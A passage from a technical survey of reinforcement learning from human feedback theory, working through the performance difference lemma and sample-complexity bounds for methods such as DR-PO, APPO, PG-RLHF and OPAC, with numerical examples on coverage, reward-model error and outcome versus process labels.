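For a policy with a separate parameter for every state and action, this is the same update as the natural policy gradient (NPG), a gradient method that measures step length by the change in action probabilities instead of the change in parameters. Chang and colleagues regard PPO as a heuristic approximation to NPG that scales to large models.

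If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, so do the Q-values, and the regret at one state takes four steps to bound.

1. By the update rule, KL(π*‖πₜ) − KL(π*‖πₜ₊₁) equals α times the average of Qₜ under π*, minus the logarithm of the average of exp(αQₜ) under πₜ.
2. Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality for bounded random variables, limits that logarithm to α times the average of Qₜ under πₜ, plus α²/8.
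3. So α times the payoff that π* gains over πₜ in this round is at most the drop in divergence plus α²/8.
4. Over T rounds the drops add up to at most KL(π*‖π₁), which is at most ln A if π₁ is uniform. The regret is therefore at most ln A/α + αT/8, and α = √(8 ln A/T) makes this √(T ln A/2).

Dividing by T and adding up the H steps gives

J_r̂(π*) − J_r̂(π̂) ≤ H √(ln A / (2T)).

For responses of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a target of 0.1, the bound requires about 5.4 million updates. Treating each whole response as a single action would reduce H to 1 and make ln A 100 times larger, so the bound would require about 54,000 updates. The token-level figure is 100 times higher because the proof allows for a loss of up to the entire reward at each of the 100 positions, which can't happen in any actual response.

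Treating whole responses as actions is not computable in practice, however, because the update has to normalise weights over about 10⁴⁷⁰ responses. The payoff is r̂ in every round, so all 54,000 updates can be combined into one, which multiplies the starting policy by exp(c·r̂) with c of about 21,600. But to sample from the result token by token, a trainer would still need the total weight of all possible continuations of each partial response. The token-level update normalises over only 50,000 tokens, at the states that come up, and it uses Qₜ, an average that the trainer can estimate by sampling.

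The figure of 5.4 million is also a worst case, since it allows the payoffs to change arbitrarily between rounds. With exact Q-values at every state, H greedy updates would find the best policy under r̂. The first makes the last token optimal after every prefix, the second does the same for the token before it, and so on. Estimated values are harder to use because they describe the old policy, not the one a greedy switch produces. Kakade avoided this problem by working backwards from the last step. Online learning avoids it by fixing πₜ before estimating Qₜ, so the estimates are always for the right policy. The regret bound accounts for the loss from choosing πₜ without them.

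A good starting policy reduces the number of updates. The ln A in step 4 bounds the initial divergence from π* when training starts from a uniform policy, but language-model training starts from π_ref. Summed over the comparator's states, the initial divergence is then the KL divergence between the comparator's and π_ref's distributions over whole responses. If the comparator makes each of 100 tokens at most 1.1 times as likely as π_ref does, this is at most about 9.5, compared with 100·ln A ≈ 1,082. With the step size adjusted to match, the number of updates falls from 5.4 million to about 48,000.

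The guarantee covers the mixture, but developers normally keep the final policy. With exact values for a fixed reward, the final policy is at least as good as the mixture. Each update shifts probability towards actions with higher Qₜ, so the value can't fall, for the same reason as in policy iteration. This argument no longer holds when the values are estimated.

### Resetting to states in the data

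The optimisation error averages over the comparator's states, so Q-value estimates that are accurate only in states that πₜ visits may be of little use. Kakade and Langford addressed this by starting runs from a broad distribution over states. Chang and colleagues take the starting points from a dataset. Their algorithm, Dataset Reset Policy Optimization (DR-PO), fits r̂ to M comparisons between responses from π_ref, sets π₁ = π_ref, and then repeats the following steps.

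1. Cut a stored response from π_ref at a random position.
2. Sample the next token from π_ref or πₜ with equal probability, and let πₜ finish the response.
3. Record the reward under r̂ from the cut onwards. After N such runs, fit an estimate Q̂ₜ by least squares.
4. Update the policy by exponential weights, with a KL penalty of weight β that pulls it back towards π_ref.

The analysis assumes that the function classes contain r* and the Q-functions of every policy produced during training. It also assumes three concentrability conditions, one for each part of the split.

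- C_traj is the largest ratio between the probabilities of a whole response under π* and under π_ref. It controls the reward error on the comparator.
- C* is the single-policy coefficient from before, which compares states and actions instead of whole responses. It controls the errors in Q̂ₜ. In general C* is at most C_traj. For text they are equal, since the last state and action together make up the whole response.
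- C_near(B) is the largest ratio for whole responses over all policies whose KL divergence from π_ref is at most B at every state. It controls the reward error on the learner.

If the total reward is at most 1, the theorem bounds the gap, up to constants, by

(√C_traj + √C_near(T/β)) · ε_r + 2H√C* · ε_Q + 2H^1.5 ln C*/√T + βH ln C*.

Here ε_r is the error of the reward fit, which shrinks as 1/√M, and ε_Q is the error of the Q-value fit, which shrinks as 1/√N. The third term is the regret of the updates. It has a factor of H^1.5 in the theorem, but the lemma Chang and colleagues use to derive it gives only H at their step size. The last term is the bias from the KL penalty. The number of comparisons needed to reach a gap of ε is of order (C_traj + C_near)/ε². The algorithm uses standard methods, maximum likelihood and least squares.

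The weak point is C_near. Chang and colleagues show that each update can add at most 1/β to the divergence from π_ref, which is why the radius is T/β. A gap of ε requires T of order 1/ε² and β of order ε, so the radius grows as 1/ε³. For H = 100, ε = 0.1 and ln C* = 1, it is about 10¹³. Every πₜ is π_ref reweighted by the exponential of a discounted sum of past Q-estimates, and that sum never exceeds 1/β, so a radius of 1/β is enough, but that is still 3,000 in the example. A policy that always picks a token that has probability 10⁻⁹ under π_ref has a divergence of only 21 at that state. A radius of 3,000 therefore excludes almost nothing, and C_near is in effect the all-policy coefficient. Chang and colleagues call their assumption single-policy concentrability and note that C_near is finite whenever the radius is, but for a large vocabulary it can still be extremely large.

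The Q-values must also be estimated very accurately. With H = 100 and C* = 50, keeping the Q-value term 2H√C*·ε_Q below 0.1 requires ε_Q of about 0.00007 on a scale from 0 to 1. That takes on the order of 2·10⁸ runs per update, ignoring logarithmic factors. These runs need no human judgement, but their total number over all T updates grows as 1/ε⁴.

Resetting still did well in experiments. On summaries of Reddit posts, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time, against 62% for PPO, at a similar distance from the reference policy. When Chang and colleagues varied the share of rollouts that began from a reset, the win rate rose from 61% with no resets to 69% when every rollout began from one. The rise was not steady, and each setting had only one training run. These experiments do not test the theorem, because they used PPO updates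 instead of NPG and reset to partial human-written summaries instead of samples from π_ref. Human summaries are arguably closer to what a good comparator would produce, so the gain is consistent with the comparator-state reading.

### Letting an adversary choose the reward

DR-PO needs C_near because the learner might drift to responses that r̂ overvalues. Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, remove that part of the gap by adjusting the reward adversarially against the learner. Their setting is also harder, because the learner has only a fixed dataset from a policy μ, does not know the transitions and cannot interact further with the task.

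Write G_r(π) = J_r(π) − J_r(μ) for the gain of π over the data policy, and let D(r, r̂) be the average absolute disagreement between r and r̂ about the difference in reward between two trajectories from the data. In round t, the algorithm (APPO) picks the reward rₜ that minimises

G_r(πₜ) + λ · D(r, r̂),

so rₜ makes the current policy look as bad as possible without straying far from r̂. The policy then takes an exponential-weights step with its Q-values under rₜ.

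The lemma enters this algorithm twice. Computing G_r(πₜ) appears to require running πₜ, which is impossible with fixed data. But with the states and actions from μ and the values from πₜ, the lemma gives

G_r(πₜ) = Σₕ E[Vₕ^πₜ(s) − Qₕ^πₜ(s, a)], with (s, a) from dₕ^μ,

and the dataset contains samples of exactly these states and actions. Kang and Oh then search over Q-functions directly. By the Bellman equation, any candidate Q-function f for πₜ implies a reward, namely f(s, a) minus the expected value of f at the next state under πₜ. To compute that reward, the algorithm estimates the transitions from the data.

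The second use of the performance difference lemma is to bound the optimisation error. Because the search is over Q-functions, the chosen fₜ is the exact Q-function of πₜ for the reward it implies, so the term with ε_Q disappears. This reward changes every round, but the exponential-weights bound allows payoffs to change. Kang and Oh state the resulting average as H√(ln A/(2T)) for a total reward of at most 1. Their written steps give twice that, but Hoeffding's lemma with a step size twice theirs gives the stated constant.

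To see why the reward error on the learner drops out, write the gap as a sum of four differences:

G_r*(π*) − G_r*(πₜ) = [G_r*(π*) − G_r̂(π*)] + [G_r̂(π*) − G_rₜ(π*)] + [G_rₜ(π*) − G_rₜ(πₜ)] + [G_rₜ(πₜ) − G_r*(πₜ)].

The first bracket is the reward error on the comparator, and the third is the optimisation error. By the definition of concentrability, the second bracket is at most C_traj·D(rₜ, r̂), and so at most λ·D(rₜ, r̂) if λ exceeds C_traj. Since rₜ minimises the objective, its score is no higher than that of r*. Rearranging this inequality shows that the second and fourth brackets together are at most λ·D(r*, r̂), which depends only on how well r̂ fits the data. The bound does not involve the responses that πₜ produces, so only the comparator needs coverage.

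With constants and most logarithms left out, the theorem bounds the gap by

C_traj · κ√(H/M) + H√(HT/N) + H√(ln A/T),

where M is the number of labelled pairs, N the number of unlabelled ones, and κ a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible total reward. (A further term for the transition model is smaller when T is large.) The number of comparisons grows as C_traj²/ε², whereas DR-PO's grows as (C_traj + C_near)/ε². For C_traj = 13,800, the square is about 190 million, so the removal of C_near comes at a price.

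The unlabelled data are a bigger problem. The policy πₜ depends on every function selected in earlier rounds, so the dataset has to be representative for each of |F|^T possible policies, where |F| is the number of candidate Q-functions. The logarithm of |F|^T puts a factor of T inside the square root. Since T grows as 1/ε², the unlabelled data must grow as H⁵/ε⁴. With the factor ln A included, that is about 10¹⁵ trajectories for H = 100 and ε = 0.1. Kang and Oh present this as a trade-off against an earlier pessimistic method, which needs only order 1/ε² unlabelled trajectories but has to solve a nested optimisation problem that they consider intractable.

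In tests on simulated robot-arm tasks with 500 or 1,000 comparisons, a simplified version had the best average rank of five methods, 2.1 against 2.3 for a plain learned reward with a standard offline algorithm. Results varied widely by task. With 500 comparisons, its success rate was 64% against 0.3% on pressing a button behind a wall, but 27% against 87% on a sweeping task. The theory sets λ from C_traj, which depends on the unknown π*, so in practice λ has to be tuned.

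### Collecting comparisons during training

DR-PO and APPO both assume that someone has already collected data that cover a good policy. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*, drop this assumption and let the algorithm look for good states itself. Their main algorithm, PG-RLHF, handles discounted tasks with unknown transitions and a reward that is linear in known features, r(s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ*. It runs in N phases:

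1. It adds the latest policy's states and actions to a growing *coverage distribution*.
2. People compare M pairs of trajectories. One of each pair comes from an earlier policy, started somewhere in the coverage distribution at that time, and the other from a fixed baseline policy.
3. Maximum likelihood gives a new estimate of the reward.
4. T rounds of NPG optimise this reward plus a bonus of 1/(1 − γ) for any action whose features the coverage distribution has not yet explored enough.

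No policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) in true reward, so at an unexplored state the comparator cannot do better than a learner that collects the bonus. Du and colleagues therefore need to bound the advantages only at explored states, and they add a separate term for how often the learner collects bonuses.

Their proof applies the lemma to the whole gap under the true reward instead of using the three-part split. The reward error then enters through the Q-values, because the algorithm fits them to r̂ instead of r*. The split leads to the same errors in Q if the lemma is applied to the sum of its two reward-error parts, which is the difference in value between π* and π̂ under the reward r* − r̂.

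To control these errors, Du and colleagues use a *trajectory-level elliptical potential* argument. Let φ(τ) be the sum of the features along a trajectory τ. The error in its estimated reward is φ(τ)·(μ̂ − μ*), and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most

‖φ(τ)‖_Σ⁻¹ · ‖μ̂ − μ*‖_Σ,

where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the feature differences x in past comparisons, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The second factor shrinks as 1/√M. The first measures how unusual τ is relative to those comparisons, and it can't remain large for long. A vector in an unusual direction raises the determinant of the accumulated matrix by a large factor, and in d dimensions that determinant grows only polynomially with the number of vectors. The squared norms therefore add up to about d·ln N over N phases. This is the elliptical potential lemma, which earlier work applied to single states and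 actions with observed rewards. Comparisons reveal only a difference between two sums, so Du and colleagues keep each trajectory as one vector throughout.

The data contain differences φ(τ) − φ(τ′), but the error involves φ(τ) alone. To relate the two, the analysis adds and subtracts the baseline policy's features φ(τ′), which leaves the difference, covered by the potential argument, and φ(τ′) itself. Du and colleagues assume that in every direction the mean square of the difference is at least a fixed fraction of the mean square of φ(τ′), whatever policy produces τ. This condition fails if some feature has the same total in every trajectory, because comparisons then carry no information about its weight. It also fails if all the baseline's trajectories have identical features, because comparing the baseline with itself would then give a difference of zero.

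Four of the five terms in the theorem's bound are statistical. Let w be the threshold above which an action counts as unexplored. Up to factors of d and 1/(1 − γ), these terms are 1/√T for the NPG regret, √(wN)/m^(1/4) for fitting Q-values with m samples, √(wN)/M^(1/4) for the reward, and 1/(wN) for exploration. Reducing the exploration term to ε requires wN of order 1/ε, and each phase then needs about 1/ε⁶ comparisons. This is far more than the 1/ε² that offline methods need, but they start from a dataset with good coverage, while PG-RLHF has to build one.

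The fifth term is 2√(A·ε_bias)/(1 − γ), and more data do not reduce it. Here ε_bias measures how badly the best linear fit on the coverage distribution predicts Q-values at the comparator's states. It is zero for finite state spaces and for linear MDPs, whose rewards and transitions are both linear in known features. With a vocabulary of A = 50,000 and γ = 0.99, an ε_bias of one in a million makes this term about 45, on a scale where values can reach 100. The comparator's states therefore still need to be covered, and exploration achieves this only as far as the features generalise. Du and colleagues also prove a version for two-layer neural networks, with an extra error that shrinks as the network's width to the power −1/16, so halving that error takes a network about 65,000 times as wide.

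Du and colleagues collect comparisons once per phase, then reuse the estimated reward for T rounds of NPG, each of which needs about as many samples as the reward fit. Human judgements therefore make up only about 1/T of all samples, which they offer as an explanation for why RLHF needs so little feedback. The number of comparisons can still be large. For a task with 22 states and 5 actions, their experiment's settings are 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons, or 75,000 in total.

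### Exact maximisers and what the lemma replaces

A proof can assume that π̂ maximises J_r̂ exactly, which makes the optimisation error, the middle term of the decomposition, at most zero. Such proofs rely on a planning oracle, a procedure that returns the exact best policy for a given reward. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) uses this argument when the transitions are known, and allows a small error when it has to estimate them. Its algorithm explores without any reward, collects all human comparisons in one batch, and returns the policy with the highest estimated value.

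The lemma makes the oracle unnecessary. It gives a bound for every policy that training passes through, however far from optimal, so it suits algorithms that improve a policy by small steps, as PPO does. The bound then includes two terms that an exact maximiser would avoid, a regret of order H/√T and, in DR-PO, an error of 2H√C*·ε_Q for the estimated values. For text, covering the comparator's states adds no new condition on the data, because C* equals C_traj, which the reward error on the comparator already requires. The lemma does still add a factor of H to the errors. In tasks where many paths lead to the same state, C* can be much smaller than C_traj, and the reward fit then needs more coverage than the lemma does.

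Zhan and colleagues use the lemma for a technical step in linear MDPs, where they need accurate value estimates for infinitely many policies at once. They prove accuracy for a finite grid of policies and use the lemma to extend it to the rest. If the action probabilities of two policies differ by at most e in total at every state, and no Q-value exceeds 1 in size, the lemma shows that their values differ by at most eH, where H is the episode length, so a fine enough grid represents the whole class. Their method avoids small policy steps, but to choose what people should compare, it searches for the pair of policies whose expected features differ most in directions that the data do not yet cover. Kang and Oh describe this search as computationally intractable.

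Zhan and colleagues also study comparisons in which a person sees one state and two possible actions and judges which action is better. They assume that the answers follow a logistic model of the optimal advantages A^π*, the same quantities that appear in the learner-state reading. The number of comparisons grows as the square of a factor that is exponential in the largest possible difference in reward. If the total reward can reach 10, but no action loses more than 1 when play is optimal afterwards, this factor falls from about 22,000 to about 5. This alone reduces the number of comparisons nearly 19-million-fold. However, the annotators would have to judge each action by how well an optimal policy could continue from it, which is harder than comparing two finished responses.

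## How errors in the learned reward enter the bound

Two terms of the three-part split come from errors in the learned reward. If e(τ) = r̂(τ) − r*(τ) is the error in the total reward of a trajectory τ, these two terms sum to E_π̂[e] − E_π*[e], where the subscript is the policy that generates τ.

Comparisons do not fix the level of r̂, so no amount of data can bound either term alone. The unknown constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because people compare responses to the same prompt. The remedy, as in the analysis of DR-PO, is to subtract the error on a baseline trajectory for the same prompt, generated by some policy μ:

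(E_π̂[e] − E_μ[e]) − (E_π*[e] − E_μ[e]).

The total is the same, but each bracket is now an error in the reward difference between two trajectories, which can be detected from comparisons. The usual baseline is the policy that generated the data. If both trajectories in each pair are drawn independently from μ, the mean squared error in their reward difference is 2·Var_μ(e). Comparisons therefore limit how much the error varies across the data.

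When each response counts as one action, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality carries this over to any other policy π:

(E_π[e] − E_μ[e])² ≤ (E_π[π/μ] − 1) · Var_μ(e).

In the earlier example, the comparator gives response A half the time, the data contain A 1% of the time, and r̂ is wrong by 0.2 on A alone. The mean ratio is about 25 and the variance about 0.0004, so the error in the difference is at most 0.098, and the actual error equals this bound.

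### The maximum-likelihood guarantee

The variance depends on the number of comparisons, M, and on the shape of the logistic curve. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) prove a guarantee for a set of N candidate rewards that includes the true one, assuming every total reward lies between 0 and R.

1. Fix a pair of trajectories. The expected log loss of a guessed difference z is lowest at the true difference, and its second derivative is σ′(z), the slope of the logistic curve. A guess that is off by x therefore costs at least x²·σ′(R)/2 in extra loss, since the slope is smallest at the largest possible difference.
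2. By definition, r̂ fits the recorded answers at least as well as r* does. A concentration inequality, applied to all N candidates at once, then shows that with probability at least 95% the extra expected loss of r̂ is at most c·ln(20N)/M. The constant c grows roughly in proportion to R.
3. Combining the two steps, the mean squared error of a reward difference is at most 2c·ln(20N)/(M·σ′(R)).

The exponential factor is

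1/σ′(R) = e^R + 2 + e^(−R),

which is about 150 for R = 5. It grows exponentially because large differences make the answers nearly certain. With a difference of 5, people pick the worse response once in 149 comparisons, and with a difference of 6, once in 404. Only these rare answers tell the two cases apart.

For 1,000 candidates and a root-mean-square error of 0.1, the guarantee requires about 70,000 comparisons if R = 1, 7 million if R = 5 and 2 billion if R = 10. A neural reward model has far more than 1,000 effective candidates, so these figures are useful only for comparing values of R. They also overstate the comparisons needed when most pairs in the data are close in quality, because the proof uses the curve's smallest slope for every pair.

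The size of the multiplier depends partly on the method of proof. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) uses an earlier guarantee whose multiplier is 2·(16R·e^(2R))². At R = 5 this is about 6 trillion, while Ren and Xie's 2c/σ′(R) is roughly 7,000. The earlier guarantee allows learned differences of up to 2R and then squares the exponential. Jia and colleagues regard some exponential dependence on R as inherent in the Bradley–Terry model, although certain exploration schemes avoid it when the learner chooses what to compare.

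### Errors that cancel within a trajectory

So far we have treated each trajectory as a whole, but the performance difference lemma works step by step, and the Q-values used in a policy update require a reward for each step. A person comparing two finished trajectories judges only their total rewards. If r̂ is 0.3 too high at one step and 0.3 too low at another in the same trajectory, the total is still correct, so the comparison labels don't reveal the errors.

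If we apply the single-action inequality to whole trajectories, its ratio can grow exponentially with the horizon H. For example, suppose a task has one state per step and two actions, and the data were collected by choosing between the actions uniformly at random. A policy that always takes the same action has a state-action ratio of 2 at every step, but its ratio for whole trajectories is 2^H, or about 10³⁰ for H = 100.

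Jia and colleagues show that the smaller ratio is enough. Let C(π) be the largest ratio dₕ^π(s, a)/dₕ^μ(s, a) over all steps, states and actions, so that C(π*) is C*. Their *change-of-trajectory-measure lemma* concerns any per-step function f whose total f(τ) lies between −1 and 1:

E_π[f(τ)²] ≤ 7,425 · H³ · C(π) · E_μ[f(τ)²].

With f = r̂ − r*, it says that a reward whose totals are accurate on the data also has accurate totals under π.

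A two-step task shows why errors that cancel on some trajectories still show up in the data. The first action is x or y, both lead to the same state, and the second action is u or v. Suppose r̂ is 0.3 too high on x, 0.3 too low on u and correct otherwise. The total is then correct on "xu", where the errors cancel, and on "yv", which has none. If the data contained only these two trajectories, they would not reveal the errors, and a policy that does "xv" would have an error of 0.3. But the middle state does not record the first action, so the data policy cannot match its second action to its first. If it picks each action half the time, "xv" and "yu" each make up a quarter of the data, and r̂ gives the wrong total for both.

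The proof extends this reasoning to H steps.

1. Given the state at step h, what came before is independent of what comes after. If the sum of f over the remaining steps varied a lot from that state, no earlier sum could always cancel it, and the total would often be large. When totals on the data are nearly always small, most states the data visit must therefore have a nearly fixed sum before them and the opposite sum after them.
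2. At most transitions between two such states, f is close to the difference between their fixed sums.
3. States and transitions that break these rules are rare in the data. Under π they can be at most C(π) times as common, and adding this up over the steps gives a factor of H·C(π).
4. On a trajectory that avoids them all, the fixed sums cancel between neighbouring steps, as values do in Kakade and Langford's proof. A small error remains at each step, so the total can be about H times as large as the errors allowed on the data. Squaring this gives the other H².

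Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, simplify the proof and reduce the power of H. Ren and Xie use the improved result in a form that suits comparisons:

(E_π[f(τ)] − E_μ[f(τ)])² ≤ H · C(π) · Var_μ(f(τ)).

This inequality bounds an average instead of a mean square, and the average is enough to bound a gap in value. In the 100-step task with two actions, the multiplier falls from about 15 billion to 200. In the two-step task, the left side for "xv" is 0.09 and the right side is 2 · 2 · 0.045 = 0.18.

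The sharper inequality follows from the performance difference lemma. Let V and A be the values and advantages of μ when f is the reward, from a fixed starting state.

1. The lemma writes E_π[f(τ)] − E_μ[f(τ)] as the sum over steps of the average of Aₕ under dₕ^π.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the definition of C(π), the square of this sum is at most H·C(π) times the sum over steps of E_μ[Aₕ²].
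3. On a data trajectory, f(τ) minus its mean equals the sum of the terms fₕ + Vₕ₊₁(sₕ₊₁) − Vₕ(sₕ). Each term averages to zero given everything before it, so the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up to Var_μ(f(τ)).
4. The advantage Aₕ is the average of such a term given the state and action. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, so the sum of E_μ[Aₕ²] is at most Var_μ(f(τ)).

Two per-step errors can therefore mask each other only if they also cancel in the advantages, in which case they don't harm any policy the data cover.

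For text, where C* equals C_traj, the new result does not reduce the coverage requirement, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. The single-action inequality already gives the same dependence on coverage, without the factor of H. The new result helps in tasks such as robot control, where many histories lead to the same state.

### Labels for outcomes and labels for steps

Developers who train models to reason must decide whether to pay for *process labels*, which judge each step, or only for *outcome labels*, which judge the result. Jia and colleagues use their lemma to argue that outcome labels are nearly as informative. They fit a per-step reward to the observed totals on half of the data, then use it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half. Any offline algorithm that expects step rewards can then run on the result. For total rewards of at most 1 and n labelled trajectories,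 the error in a policy's value is of order

H^1.5 · √(C(π) · log N / n).

The sharper inequality reduces the factor of H^1.5 in the bound to H^0.5. With H = 100, C(π) = 2 and log N = 10, the number of trajectories needed to bring the bound down to 0.1 falls from about 2 billion to 200,000, ignoring constants. This method requires all-policy concentrability, while a pessimistic version needs only single-policy concentrability.

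Process labels have sometimes done better than outcome labels in experiments on hard mathematics problems. Jia and colleagues suggest that any such advantage comes from the algorithms, not from a lack of information in outcome labels. Their theorem makes this plausible but does not prove it, because the theorem holds only up to factors of H, which can be in the thousands for a long chain of reasoning.

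The performance difference lemma can also be used to make process labels from outcomes. By the lemma, the advantages of a fixed policy μ′ along another policy's trajectories sum in expectation to the other policy's value minus J(μ′). Since J(μ′) is constant, using these advantages as rewards does not change how policies rank. A trainer can estimate them by having μ′ finish many partial responses and scoring the results. If the estimates have root-mean-square error ε_A on data that cover every policy with ratio C, the gap is at most 2H√C·ε_A plus the optimisation error.

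Q-values do not have this property, although several training methods use them as step rewards. In the earlier task, the rewards are 1 for "aa", 0 for "ab" and 0.6 for anything that starts with b. If μ′ always writes b, the Q-values along "aa" are 0 and 1, for a total of 1, and those along "ba" are 0.6 and 0.6, for a total of 1.2. Maximising the total therefore selects the worse response, because Q-values count the same future reward again at every step. The advantages add up to 0.4 for "aa" and 0 for "ba", which is the right order with the right difference. Jia and colleagues construct a task in which maximising Q-values loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

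### When totals are enough offline

Ren and Xie ask exactly what a learner loses when a fixed dataset contains only totals. Their algorithm, OPAC, works like APPO, except that it chooses the reward and the value function separately and penalises any mismatch between them under the Bellman equation. The proof applies the performance difference lemma to the gap between the learned policy and the data policy, once with the true reward and once with the reward that the chosen value function implies. The theorem requires that

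- the true reward is among the candidates,
- some candidate nearly satisfies the Bellman equation of each policy,
- the candidates are nearly closed under Bellman updates with any candidate reward (*Bellman completeness*), and
- the data cover the comparator's states and actions.

With a reward of up to 1 per step, reaching a gap of ε then takes on the order of H⁴C*/ε² trajectories. Ren and Xie also construct tasks in which every algorithm needs at least on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories, even though C* is at most 2 and the transitions are deterministic. The best known lower bound for process labels is H³/ε², so they estimate that outcome labels require more trajectories by a factor of H.

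Noise in the labels accounts for much of this increase. In the hard tasks, each label is either 0 or H, with an average equal to the true total. With exact totals, a learner could solve for all the step rewards from about H trajectories. The upper and lower bounds also match less closely than they appear to, because the upper bound omits logarithmic factors in the number of candidates. The hard tasks have 2^H possible rewards, so the logarithm is proportional to H.

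For comparisons, OPAC replaces the squared error on total rewards with the log loss. The number of pairs it needs keeps the same leading dependence on H, C* and ε, but is multiplied by 1 + 2/σ′(H). Ren and Xie treat this multiplier as a constant of the preference model, but it is constant only if the range of total rewards stays fixed. When each step can add 1 to the total, the multiplier is about a billion at H = 20.

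According to the bounds, OPAC needs far less data than APPO. However, the bounds hide logarithmic factors, including the logarithm of the number of policies that training might produce. This logarithm can grow with the number of rounds, as it does for APPO. It stays small if, for example, the value functions are linear in a few features, because a sum of linear functions is also linear.

All of these results assume that the objective is a sum over steps. Suppose instead that a trajectory has reward 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, as when a single wrong line invalidates a proof. Ren and Xie show that an offline learner may then need on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C* is at most 2. In their example, only one sequence of actions succeeds, and random data almost never contain it. Letting the state record the whole history and giving the reward at the last step would make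 the objective a sum again, but C* would then be 2^H.

### Exploring with outcome labels

A learner that gathers its own data can seek out states missing from that data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) prove that order C_cov·d·H³/ε² episodes are enough when the total reward is at most 1. Here d measures the size of the function classes, and the *coverability* C_cov is the smallest concentrability that a single data distribution can achieve against all policies. The theorem assumes realisability and Bellman completeness, and it extends to feedback from comparisons.

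In each round, the algorithm picks an optimistic value function together with a reward r̂ that fits the reward totals seen so far. It then runs H episodes. In episode h, the new policy acts for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy acts for the rest. Episodes that switch just before and just after step h differ only in which policy acts at that step. If r̂ predicts the totals well in both, its error can contribute little to the advantage over the reference policy at step h. By the performance difference lemma, these contributions sum to the reward error of the whole policy. Separating the steps this way adds one of the three factors of H in the bound.

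Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward first and exploring afterwards can require infinitely many samples, because the exploring policy may never visit a region where the fitted reward is wrong and so never correct it. This does not contradict the guarantee for PG-RLHF, which relies on an exploration bonus and linear rewards.

Linearity matters when the learner sees only the total reward of each trajectory. A sum of linear rewards is linear in the summed features, which is why the elliptical potential argument could treat each trajectory as one vector. Chen and colleagues construct a two-step task with known transitions in which each reward is a nonlinear function of a linear score in d dimensions. Known algorithms need about d²/ε² episodes if they see the reward after each step, but every algorithm needs a number exponential in d if it sees only the total. Coverability must be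 exponentially large in this task, since otherwise this result would contradict their own upper bound. A learner that sees the reward at each step can manage without good coverability by exploiting the structure of each reward, but the sum of the two rewards no longer has that structure.

### Labellers who misjudge the agent

More data cannot correct labels that rest on a false belief. A labeller who judges an unfinished response has to guess how the agent will continue. Modelling comparisons between actions as following the optimal advantages amounts to assuming that the labeller expects the agent to act optimally from then on.

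The lemma limits the damage. Let the comparator be the best policy that the agent is able to carry out, and suppose that the agent learns to take the actions that labellers favour. Let δ be the most that the agent could gain at any state by taking the comparator's action once and then continuing as it actually does. Every average advantage in the comparator-state reading is then at most δ, so in a discounted task

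J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ δ/(1 − γ).

In the two-token task, a labeller who expects a perfect second token prefers to start with a, which could lead to a reward of 1. An agent that gets the second token wrong half the time earns only 0.5 by starting with a, but would earn 0.6 by starting with b, so δ is 0.1. With H = 2 in place of 1/(1 − γ), the bound is 0.2, and the actual loss is 0.1.

The bound assumes that the agent learns the labellers' preferences exactly, so errors from limited data add to the loss. It also requires δ to be small at every state the comparator visits. With γ = 0.99, a δ of 0.01 allows a loss of 1, when values can reach 100. If labellers misjudge what the agent will earn after any action by at most m, then δ is at most 2m, but it can be much smaller. For example, a labeller who overestimates the agent's earnings by the same amount after every action still ranks the actions correctly,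 so the error causes no loss.

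## Bounds that do without the lemma: optimism, pessimism and reductions

If π̂ maximises J_r̂ exactly, the optimisation error is at most zero, and the three-part split of the gap shrinks to two terms:

J_r*(π*) − J_r*(π̂) ≤ [J_r*(π*) − J_r̂(π*)] + [J_r̂(π̂) − J_r*(π̂)].

The first bracket is how much r̂ undervalues the comparator, and the second is how much it overvalues the learner. Each bracket compares one policy's value under two rewards, so the bound contains no advantage terms.

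The same bound holds for the KL-regularised objective if π̂ maximises that objective under r̂. Each bracket contains the same policy's penalty twice, with opposite signs, so the penalty cancels. The bound is therefore the same for every β, and proving a faster rate requires an argument that uses the shape of the penalty. If training includes the penalty but the gap is measured in plain reward, a term of up to β·KL(π*‖π_ref) remains.

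This argument assumes a planning oracle that returns an optimal policy under r̂. If the policy's value under r̂ is e below the maximum, the bound increases by e, and neither bracketed term limits e. Real training does not guarantee that e is small.

### Removing one of the two errors

Suppose a task has two responses, A and B, whose true rewards relative to a baseline response are 1 and 0.6. The learner estimates 0.9 ± 0.1 for A and 1.0 ± 0.5 for B. If it chooses by the estimates alone, it picks B and loses 0.4 in true reward.

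A pessimistic learner uses the lower ends of the ranges, 0.8 and 0.5, and picks A. In general, if a reward r_low never overvalues a policy, the second bracket is at most zero, so the gap is at most J_r*(π*) − J_r_low(π*), which is 0.2 here. More uncertainty about B would not change this figure, so a fixed dataset needs to cover only the comparator.

An optimistic learner uses the upper ends, 1.0 and 1.5, and picks B. Now the first bracket is at most zero, and the gap is at most the overvaluation of the learner's own choice, 0.9. Both the choice and the bound are worse, but the bound involves only a response that the learner has just produced. If the learner can ask for new comparisons, it gets them for that response. Once its estimate for B has moved to 0.65 ± 0.1, the upper end is 0.75 and the learner switches to A. Regret proofs for optimistic methods bound how often the learner can choose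 a response that it greatly overvalues.

### One policy under two models

For text, the transitions are known. A robot has to estimate them, and a planner can then only find the best policy for r̂ in the estimated model. Each bracket now compares the values of one policy under two models. The *simulation lemma*, as Foster and Rakhlin state it, breaks this difference into steps:

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = Σₕ E[rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a) + Σₛ′ (P(s′|s, a) − P̂(s′|s, a)) · Vₕ₊₁^π(s′)].

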